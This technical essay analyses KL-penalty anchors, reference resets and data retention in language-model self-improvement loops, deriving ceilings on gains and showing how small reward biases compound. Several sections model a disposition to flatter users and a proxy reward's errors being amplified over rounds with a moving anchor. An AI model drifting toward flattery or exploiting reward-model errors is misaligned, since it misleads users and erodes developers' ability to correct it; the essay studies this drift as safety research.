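# Does anchoring a self-improving model to its starting point cap its gains?

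## Self-improvement loops, anchors and the question of a cap

In a self-improvement loop, a language model supplies its own training material. The model produces outputs, an automatic procedure scores or filters them, the model is trained on the result, and the updated model starts the next round. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the interest in such loops. Expert-written data is scarce and expensive, and a model that already performs at the level of its teachers has less to learn from human feedback. Their definition allows helpers such as a separate scoring model, but it doesn't allow people to label or correct outputs while the loop runs. It also requires later rounds to build on earlier ones.

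Each round can move the model further from the initial model, meaning the model as it stood before the first round. Developers want the changes that improve its mathematics or code. Other changes may be unwanted, such as a growing tendency to flatter the user. A behavioural tendency of this kind, visible across many prompts, is a disposition. To slow the drift, developers can use an anchor, a training device that holds the model near a reference, often the initial model itself. But the initial model is also weaker than the model they hope to end up with, and an anchor pulls toward its weaknesses as well as its dispositions.

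### One round of the loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simple self-improvement loop. It starts with a pretrained model and a set of questions with known answers, such as 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Given a few worked examples, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer for each question. A rule then discards every response whose final answer doesn't match the known one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the remaining responses raises the probability that the model will write them. The newly trained model answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats until performance levels off.

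Other loops have the same structure but use different scores and training methods. The score may be a pass or fail, a ranking of responses, or a number, and Yang and colleagues explain that the training method depends on which is used. A score that comes from testing the answer by rule, as in STaR, is a checkable reward. No such rule exists for essays or advice, so developers use a second model trained to predict human judgements, or have the model grade itself. These scores are proxy rewards, which are imperfect substitutes for what the developer wants. In experiments, researchers use a separate gold reward to represent what the developer wants.

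An imperfect score is one way a small bias could become a large one. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses flatter the user, and that the filter keeps flattering responses at 1.1 times the rate of the others. If training reproduced the surviving mix exactly, the odds of flattery would rise by 10% each round. The share of flattering responses would rise to about 5.5% after one round, a change an evaluation could easily miss, and to about 26% after twenty. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that systematic biases may compound when one model both writes and judges. A blind spot that lets an error into the response can also let it past the judge.

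The arithmetic is only an illustration. Training does not exactly copy the mix of responses that pass the filter, and the filter's bias may fade or reverse as the responses change. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studies whether dispositions grow over rounds by planting a trait in a model and training each successive model on its predecessor's outputs.

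### The training objective

To measure how far a model has moved, researchers usually treat it as a policy, a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*).

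Capabilities and dispositions are both features of this one distribution. A model's skill at a mathematics problem is the probability it gives to correct solutions, and its tendency to flatter is the probability it gives to flattering replies across many prompts. An anchor that acts on the whole distribution has no built-in way to treat them differently.

The standard measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from a frozen reference model π_ref:

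KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two possible replies and the policy gives one of them 90%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the two distributions are identical, it is zero. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert describes how to estimate the divergence in practice by sampling a response from the policy, computing its log-probability under both models, and subtracting.

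The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it rises steeply when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. It rises much less when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's usual responses. A policy can therefore lose a good deal of variety with only a modest increase in KL.

Training with a KL penalty then maximises

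E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and β is the penalty coefficient. The coefficient works as an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, a change in the policy that costs 2 nats has to bring more than 0.2 of extra reward to be worth making. At β = 0 movement is free. A developer can also work from the other end and fix a KL budget, the largest divergence that training permits. The first project to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback did something close to this, by Lambert's account: it chose a target divergence, and a controller raised β when the policy strayed past the target and lowered it when the policy fell short, by at most 2% per update.

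Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses within the range where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, which training might otherwise reduce to a few high-scoring answers. Both reasons concern performance rather than safety. The first matters much less when a rule checks the answers, because a correct sum is correct however unusual the text around it.

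Two training methods recur in the literature on this question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores each one against the group's average, and makes the above-average ones more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring the probability of each relative to the reference model. Both methods can include an anchor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard version of GRPO subtracts the KL penalty directly in its training loss. DPO's formula includes the reference model and β.

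### Three kinds of anchor

The KL penalty is the most explicit anchor, since it measures movement and charges for it. Developers have two others, which involve no measurement.

One method is to restart each round from the initial model. In STaR, the latest model writes the new training data, but the model trained on it is always the original pretrained one. Zelikman and colleagues do this to avoid overfitting. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, do the same for mathematics and code, with the stated aim of minimising drift from the base model. Restarting limits the total change in the weights to what one round of training can produce, though earlier rounds still influence the model through the training data. No parameter like β sets the strength of this anchor, which depends on how much data each round uses and how long the training runs. The alternative is continual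 training, where each round starts from the model produced by the previous one. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, find both practices among methods descended from STaR.

The remaining anchor is original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends mixing a persistent core of human data into every round. Its concern is model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that can set in when models train on the output of earlier models. How the data is kept makes a difference. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes a scheme called Accumulate, in which all earlier data stays in the training set as new outputs join it, from Replace, in which each round trains only on the newest outputs. Under Accumulate, if every round adds as many examples as the original set held, the original data makes up half the total after one round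 and a tenth after nine. A core with a guaranteed share of every round does not thin out in this way. (The vocabulary is a trap: Koh and colleagues use "accumulating" for continual training of the weights, which is the absence of an anchor.)

Unlike the other two anchors, retained data pulls the model toward the text it contains, which may be better or worse than what the initial model would have written. Developers can also combine anchors. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a loop that keeps all its verified data from every round and fine-tunes the same base model each time.

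### Fixed and moving anchors

A KL penalty needs a reference model, which the developer chooses. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), preference training commonly uses the initial model after supervised fine-tuning, frozen for the whole run. Because this anchor is fixed, the penalty applies to all of the policy's divergence from it, including divergence from early in the run.

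A reference reset moves the anchor by replacing the frozen model with a recent checkpoint of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) motivates resets by pointing out that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, which shrinks the updates. Resetting the reference brings the measured divergence back to zero and lets the policy move again. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model with GRPO and checkable rewards, describes replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The first model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, so by the end its penalty measured distance from a model that had already been through about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

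A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can end up from where it began, while a moving anchor limits only how far it can go between resets, not the total distance. You can't tell from the value of β which kind is in use. In their DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues measure the penalty from the checkpoint that starts each cycle, so when the cycles run continually, even a large β restrains the policy only within the current cycle.

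### What "cap" could mean

The suspicion that an anchor caps a model's gains can refer to at least three different effects, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

In the simplest kind of cap, the anchored model stops improving at a lower score than the unanchored model reaches, and no amount of further training closes the gap. One would expect this if the penalty for moving away from the starting point eventually outweighs any remaining reward.

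An anchor might instead slow a model's progress without lowering the level it eventually reaches. The anchored model would then need more steps, and more computing power, to match the unanchored one. Comparing the two after a fixed number of steps cannot distinguish slower progress from a cap, because the anchored model would be behind in either case. Distinguishing them requires training both models until they stop improving.

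Confinement, by contrast, means that training makes the model more reliable at answers the initial model could already produce but never gets it to answers the initial model could not. Zhao and colleagues distinguish policy reshaping, which improves behaviour within the region a model can already reach, from effective support expansion, which brings new behaviour within reach. The word "effective" is needed because a language model gives nearly every string of text at least a tiny probability. A correct answer therefore counts as within reach only if it turns up in a realistic number of attempts.

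Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, it has most likely made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) interprets much of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards this way.

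But the anchor may not be what confines a model to its initial abilities. Zelikman and colleagues note that their method, which trains only on correct answers, learns nothing from a problem the model never solves. To work around this, they give the model the right answer as a hint and have it reason backwards. GRPO has the same gap. If every response in a group is wrong, none scores above the group's average for correctness, so the problem doesn't move the model toward a solution. Setting β to zero doesn't change this. A model's failure to exceed its initial abilities is therefore weak evidence against anchoring until someone shows that removing the anchor lets it do so.

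### The two claims

The first claim to test is that anchoring caps gains in any of these senses. It could hold for one kind of anchor but not another, or with a proxy reward but not a checkable one. Anchoring could even increase gains. *Scaling Up RL* argues that a KL penalty is worth keeping when training starts from an already capable model, because it helps stability and preserves variety in the outputs. Both might add capability over a long training run.

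The second claim is that developers will therefore loosen their anchors. If holding a model close to its origins reduces its capability, and developers compete on capability, then a safety measure that depends on the anchor will weaken whenever competition is strong. Slower progress would be enough of a motive, since computing time costs money. But developers would also have to notice the loss, judge that it outweighs the stability the anchor gives them, and loosen the anchor for that reason. Some recipes already omit the KL penalty, and Dymetman reports the argument that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, which fits the claim. Other recipes keep the penalty and reset the reference. Resetting it more often also loosens the anchor, even if β stays the same.

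## How much improvement a fixed anchor allows in theory

When the reference model stays fixed, the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence has an exact formula. This formula implies a limit on how far training can raise the probability of any response. The limit hardly matters for responses the initial model already gives occasionally, but it can matter a great deal for responses it almost never gives.

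### The best anchored policy

Take a single prompt x. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Both are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · E[log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )].

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the weights π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

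π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the single best policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result for any reward signal and any reference distribution.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor exp(r/β) is then at least 1 and at most exp(1/β). Z(x) is the average of these factors under the reference model, so it is also at least 1. No response can therefore become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. This limit is about 7 times at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. More data or computing power doesn't raise it.

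Comparing two responses to the same prompt is simpler still, because Z(x) cancels. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that the best policy multiplies the original odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(reward gap/β). Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds.

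### A right-or-wrong reward

Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the initial model's success rate on a problem. Adding up the formula over all correct responses gives the success rate of the best anchored policy:

p* = p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

| Success rate before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
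| 1% | 7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 2% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, a problem that the initial model solves 1% of the time ends up solved almost every time, while one that it solves once in a million tries ends up solved only about 2% of the time. The final success rate is above 50% if the starting odds were better than exp(−1/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1.

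Even the 2% is a large gain if the model gets a hundred tries, because its chance of at least one correct answer rises from 0.01% to 89%. An anchor that keeps single-attempt accuracy low can still allow a big increase in what the model solves over many attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to dispositions such as flattery. Suppose 5% of the initial model's replies flatter the user, and an imperfect reward scores flattering replies 0.1 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, the best policy flatters in about 12.5% of replies. At β = 0.04, which is loose enough to make the one-in-a-million solution nearly certain, it flatters in about 39%. Loosening the anchor makes both the rare skill and the flattery more common, although the skill's odds grow by a much larger factor because its reward gap is ten times larger.

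### What certainty costs

A KL budget leads to the same conclusion. A policy can eliminate wrong answers while keeping the correct responses in their original proportions. Each correct response is then 1/p times as likely as under the initial model. The log-ratio is therefore log(1/p) for every response the policy can produce, so its KL divergence from the initial model is also log(1/p). Dymetman proves that no other always-correct policy is closer to the initial model.

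Training a model to solve a problem every time therefore requires a KL divergence from the starting model of at least 0.1 nats if the starting model solves it 90% of the time, 4.6 nats if it solves it 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it solves it once in a million tries. Each tenfold drop in the starting success rate adds 2.3 nats.

These penalties explain the table. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always solving the 1% problem is 0.46, well below the 0.99 of reward to be gained. For the one-in-a-million problem, the penalty is 1.38, but the reward can't rise by more than 1. The best tradeoff there is a smaller increase, to the 2% success rate in the table.

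Partial success takes fewer nats than certain success, but it also takes more on problems the initial model rarely solves. By Dymetman's formula for the nats needed to reach a given success rate, 2 nats are enough to take the 1% problem to about 58% and the one-in-a-million problem to about 18%. If the budget is an average over prompts, training can use fewer nats on easy problems and more on hard ones. A budget of a few nats per response may then be no obstacle on a training set of moderately hard problems, but a serious obstacle on a set where the initial model almost always fails.

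This caps the gains, but only if the reference never moves. A loop that resets its reference can apply the factor again from the new starting point.

### When the reward is learned from comparisons

The example so far assumes an exact reward. With a proxy reward trained on human preferences, the amount of preference data limits the gain as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a bound that covers both limits. Within a KL budget of K nats, and with M comparisons between pairs of responses, the gain in average gold reward over the initial model is at most

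σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In Aouad and colleagues' model, there is one large pool of possible responses, and a random fraction p of them is relevant to each prompt (p no longer means a success rate). If p is small, most comparisons involve responses that are irrelevant to the prompt. Gold rewards in the pool are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and the initial policy chooses without any knowledge of them.

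The proof bounds the gain twice and keeps the smaller bound. The KL half starts from the initial policy, whose choice is unrelated to the rewards, so the reward it collects is an ordinary Gaussian draw. A standard inequality limits how much any average can rise when the distribution moves by K nats. For every positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, makes the right-hand side σ√(2K).

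The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. In this model the comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only average reward from those. At best, it picks the highest of roughly 2pM Gaussian draws. The expected maximum of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and setting N to 2pM gives this limit, except for the 1 inside the logarithm. The bound holds even when the comparisons are noisy.

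As long as K is the smaller quantity, the ceiling rises with its square root, so quadrupling K doubles the permitted gain. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of 2σ, and a budget of 8 nats allows 4σ. A ninth nat adds about 0.24σ. This kind of anchor limits gains most when it is very tight, and each further nat raises the ceiling by less.

Raising the KL budget K above log(1 + 2pM) does not raise the bound. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that threshold is 8.7 nats and the ceiling is about 4.2σ. Doubling the comparisons raises the ceiling by only 0.16σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), since a tighter budget wastes data and a looser one risks optimising the reward model's errors. They also construct cases with large budgets and datasets in which the best policy comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound, so the bound can be fairly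 close to the achievable gain, at least in their model.

### The experiment behind the bound

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, paired the responses, and used the large model to generate the preferences. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

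They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied two selection methods. With best-of-N, they kept the response with the highest proxy reward among N candidates. With the second method, they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential formula for the best anchored policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of selection.

This peak grew roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and the data for that proxy can't distinguish it from √log M. For the two larger proxies, the difference between these two fits was small but statistically significant. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did.

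The experiment is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish quickly, but much weaker evidence about the anchor. Each point is a peak over all strengths of selection, so the fits test growth with M, not the growth with the square root of K that earlier experiments had measured. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. With 8,192 samples, best-of-N moves at most about 8 nats from that model.

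The theory also doesn't match the experiment's setup, which used 128 new test prompts whose responses had appeared in no comparison. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on such responses. But real reward models generalise from text they have seen to similar text, and the theory represents all of that with the single number p. The logarithm may well be the right shape, but the formula can't be relied on to give a usable ceiling for a particular value of p.

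### Rewards that are not Gaussian

Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four prompts and found that none closely matched a Gaussian. All four had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, which suggests that real gains from searching for exceptional responses could fall short of the bound. If rewards had a long upper tail, with a few responses far better than a Gaussian would produce, the gain could exceed the bound.

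A square-root limit holds even without the Gaussian assumption. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the gain by R · √(KL/2) for rewards between 0 and R. They use Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can move between responses at a given KL divergence. For a right-or-wrong reward, this bound is too loose to be of much use. At 2 nats it permits a gain of 1, the whole range of the reward, whereas the exact calculation shows that the success rate on the one-in-a-million problem can reach only 18%.

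### From the ideal optimum to real training

All of these results describe the best policy the anchor allows, which a training run may not find. Jia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three combinations of reward size and β. In theory, the best policies for these combinations multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^5000, e^2000 and e^200. Even the smallest of these factors is too large to be a meaningful ceiling, yet the run with that factor improved more slowly and finished with lower accuracy. The formula can't explain that difference. The weaker push toward correct answers probably slowed the model's progress over a limited number of steps.

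Dymetman identifies another gap, which is that a real language model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and a very small β can then push it toward repeating a few correct answers. In a toy example, Dymetman trained a model to generate three-token sequences in which the last token had to match the first, but each token could depend only on the one before it. The model was unable to spread its probability over all nine valid sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them.

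The most consequential gap is that standard GRPO doesn't optimise the objective above. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which for a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)), with p again the success rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for an exact KL penalty. On a problem with a 1% success rate, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a nominal β of 0.5 initially acts like 0.05. The standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so normalisation at least halves the effective β on every problem. It loosens the anchor most on rarely solved problems, where the exp(1/β) ceiling would otherwise be most restrictive.

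The penalty in GRPO differs too. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that once training settles, it acts like a KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's responses. This penalty grows mainly when the model stops giving responses that the reference model usually gives. Raising a rare correct answer to 99% probability incurs a penalty of about 4.6 nats, whether the answer started at one in a thousand or one in a million. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, they find that the right answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided it didn't start at exactly zero. At β = 0.1 that bound is 99%, whereas the standard formula gives 2% for an answer that started at one in a million. The analysis assumes that training encounters the rare answer, but a group of sixteen samples will almost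 never include it.

The theory applies the penalty to whole responses, but many training runs average it over tokens. The standard GRPO objective, reproduced in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of each response. A variant in *SmartThinker* (2026) averages them over all the tokens in the group, which gives long responses more weight. Dividing both terms by the same number keeps their balance within a response, but it changes how to read a reported divergence, since 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

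Token-level penalties also change which divergence counts against each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a penalty on the whole response penalises each token for the divergence of every token after it, while a token-level penalty penalises it only for its own. An opening sentence that leads into an unusual line of argument is penalised heavily under the first and may be penalised only lightly under the second. Zhang shows that the two kinds of penalty have the same ideal policy only in a special case. Where the penalty is applied in the code also matters. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), GRPO's normalisation rescales a penalty that developers subtract from the reward, but not one that they add separately to the loss.

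For these reasons, equal values of β in different training runs aren't directly comparable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, keeping β at 0.05 and changing only how the code estimated the divergence and where it applied the penalty. The version that correctly followed the whole-response objective scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, than the GRPO-style version on mathematics tests, and about 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology.

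## What theory says about repeated rounds with a fixed or a moving anchor

The ceilings so far apply to one round of training against one reference model. Whether gains compound over the many rounds of a self-improvement loop depends on whether the developer updates the reference between rounds. A fully trained second round adds nothing if the reference stays at the initial model. If the developer moves the reference to the latest policy, every round multiplies the odds of high-reward responses again, including any that are mistakenly given a high reward.

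### Why gains stop compounding under a fixed anchor

If a developer keeps the same reward, reference model and β, a second round of training adds nothing once the first has reached the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which doesn't depend on where training started, so both rounds have the same target. Moving further from the reference would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward.

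A second round can still help in practice, because real training rarely reaches the optimum. The second round then finishes the optimization begun in the first, which one longer round would also have done.

If the reward changes between rounds, perhaps because the developer retrains the reward model on the latest outputs, the optimum also changes. But the exp(1/β) limit on how much likelier any response can become remains the same, however accurate the reward becomes.

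This argument applies to the KL penalty. STaR restarts each round from the initial weights, but this sets no such limit because the latest model generates the training data, so a solution that becomes more common in the data in one round can become more common again in the next.

### What a reset does to the optimum

Now let the developer replace the reference with the latest policy after every round. Write π₀ for the initial model. The first round leads to a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The second starts from that policy and applies the same factor again, which gives π₀ · exp(2r/β). After i rounds,

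π_i(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(i · r(x, y)/β).

This is also the best policy for a single round with the initial model as reference and a penalty coefficient of β/i, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.01. Resets divided DeepSeek's R1-Zero training run into 26 such rounds. If each round had converged, the effective penalty coefficient relative to the initial model would have been β/26.

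At β = 0.1, the first round raises the success rate on a rare skill from one in a million to about 2%. A second round leaves the rate there if the reference is still the initial model. If the reference is reset to the model from the first round, the second round multiplies the odds of success by another 22,000, and the success rate reaches about 99.8%.

The KL divergence measured in each round is a poor guide to the policy's total drift, and adding up the divergences between resets can badly underestimate it. In this example the divergence is about 0.2 nats in the first round and 3.8 in the second, yet the final policy is 13.8 nats from the initial model. The first round made correct solutions about 22,000 times as likely, a log-ratio of 10 nats. But KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all the policy's responses, and only 2% of them were correct after that round, so the measured divergence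 was small.

Even with resets, a response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies the initial probabilities. In practice, whether training ever samples the response matters more.

The equivalence also holds only for the ideal policy. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, resets reached a higher gold reward than a correspondingly lower β, so how training approaches the optimum matters too.

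### Small biases compound as well

A disposition might appear in 1% of the initial model's responses, and responses that show it might earn only 0.01 more reward than those that don't. At β = 0.1, one round multiplies its odds by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. With a fixed anchor, the rate rises to about 1.1% and stays there. If the anchor is reset after each round, the odds grow by the same factor every round.

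| Rounds completed | Rare solution, fixed anchor | Rare solution, resets | Disposition, fixed anchor | Disposition, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 99.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2% | over 99.9% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 50 | 2% | over 99.9% | 1.1% | 60% |

Resetting the anchor lets bias compound along with capability. But the skill grows much faster than the bias here because its reward gap is a hundred times larger. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have nearly all of the skill and almost none of the extra bias. The danger comes from further rounds, which a developer has a reason to run as long as some harder problems remain unsolved. Dividing β by 20 under a fixed anchor would produce the same 7%, so resets aren't uniquely risky.

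Resets also make past mistakes persist. Suppose the developer discovers the bias after 20 rounds and corrects the reward. With a fixed anchor, the best policy depends only on the current reward, so further training should bring the disposition back down to 1%. With a moving anchor, the best policy depends on the sum of all the rewards used so far. The corrected reward is the same for responses with and without the disposition, so the rate stays at 7%. To reverse the drift, the developer would have to penalise the disposition or return to an earlier reference.

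In this idealised theory, a disposition that the reward neither favours nor penalises doesn't drift. But actual training learns from a finite number of samples, so a disposition can change by accident, and with a moving anchor that change becomes part of the next round's reference. A fixed anchor would keep pulling against it.

### How training can lose a good response

Training for i rounds with resets has the same optimum as training for one round at β/i. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the initial model as the reference and lowering β can make that optimum far harder to reach.

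Their analysis focuses on coverage, meaning how readily a model produces an optimal response when sampled. They measure it by the expected number of samples needed to get one, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. They then construct a problem with a single prompt, on which the initial model needs at most six samples on average. They train the model with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which GRPO builds, and use exact gradients, so sampling noise does not affect training.

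Suppose a policy ends up within ε of the highest possible reward and stays there, for any ε up to 1/64. The theorem shows that at some earlier point in training, the policy must have needed a number of samples that grows exponentially in 1/√ε. The number of training steps grows at least as fast. This holds for any KL penalty toward the initial model, including none. Huang and colleagues call the effect coverage collapse, and it happens while the average reward is rising.

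A small example shows how average reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer. Suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) 10% of the time, a good one (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. When each response has its own adjustable score, REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average. The good response's score then rises more than four times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces it more often. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best response loses roughly half its probability before it recovers. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the loss is exponential and the recovery is extremely slow, because the best response has become too rare to contribute much to the gradient.

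### Why one penalty is too weak and another too strong

One might expect a penalty toward the initial model to protect the best response. But to let the policy come within ε of the maximum reward on this problem, β has to shrink in proportion to ε. (A right-or-wrong reward can be more forgiving, as the 1% problem in the earlier table shows.)

A penalty that weak acts too late, because KL divergence rises very little when the policy stops giving a response. If the initial model gives the best response one time in six, dropping it altogether adds only about 0.18 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.0018 at β = 0.01. The penalty does add a bonus to the reward of any response that has become rarer, equal to β times the log of the factor by which its probability has fallen. But at β = 0.01, the probability must fall 22,000-fold before the bonus reaches 0.1. By then the policy almost never produces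 the response, so the bonus has little effect on training.

A larger β would act in time, but the policy would stop well short of the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues' method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, removes this conflict by keeping the penalty strong and resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round. The strong penalty keeps each round's target within easy reach of training, and the resets let these short steps add up.

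If training solves every round exactly, coverage never gets worse, and after t rounds the shortfall from the maximum reward is at most

β · log(C) / t,

where C is the initial model's coverage figure. With β = 1 and C = 6, 18 rounds are enough to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1. The bound can be quite pessimistic. For the once-in-a-million problem at β = 1 it asks for 139 rounds, while the exact formula gives a success rate of 96% after 17.

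Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that the method tolerates some error, but their condition is strict. For the example with C = 6, it requires 25 rounds, each ending within about a millionth of a nat of its ideal policy. If this condition is met, then on at least three quarters of prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the initial model did. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so looser training may also work. Common practice is far from meeting the condition. Huang and colleagues point out that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per inner loop.

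### How far the result carries over to language models

The collapse theorem shows only that training can fail this way. Huang and colleagues designed the problem to produce the failure, with each response treated as a single choice that has its own parameter. A language model shares parameters across responses and generates each response token by token, which could lessen or worsen the collapse. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in realistic training because it appears in such a simple setting, but they haven't proved that it does.

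Their guarantees for complete algorithms instead assume a softmax policy with logits linear in fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained network, and a reward linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, the number of steps needed by simplified versions of GRPO with resets grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

In the collapse example, sampling the initial model a few dozen times and keeping the highest-scoring response would almost always find an optimal one. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from that model has similar guarantees. The plateau therefore comes from the particular training method, but a developer could easily mistake it for a limit of the model itself.

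Some recipes use a moving anchor without an explicit KL penalty. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models by fitting the log-ratio between the new policy and the latest one to the rewards, which keeps the new policy close to the latest one. Many other recipes drop the penalty and keep only clipping, which limits the credit for changing a response's probability. Huang and colleagues say it is an open question whether clipping alone preserves coverage.

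### When the model is its own judge

All of this assumes a reward worth compounding. When the model supplies the reward itself, the outcome depends on what its judgement adds.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward adds no new information. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, and the reference resets to the current model every round. The factor exp(r/β) is then the response's probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, each ideal round squares all the probabilities and rescales them. A model split 60–40 between two answers moves to 69–31 after one round and 96–4 after three, whether or not the favoured answer is right.

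Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor initial model, meaning one that gives even its most likely answer a low probability, fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The loop makes the model more confident but keeps its initial preferences. In their theory, the "optimal" response is the one to which the model already gives the highest probability.

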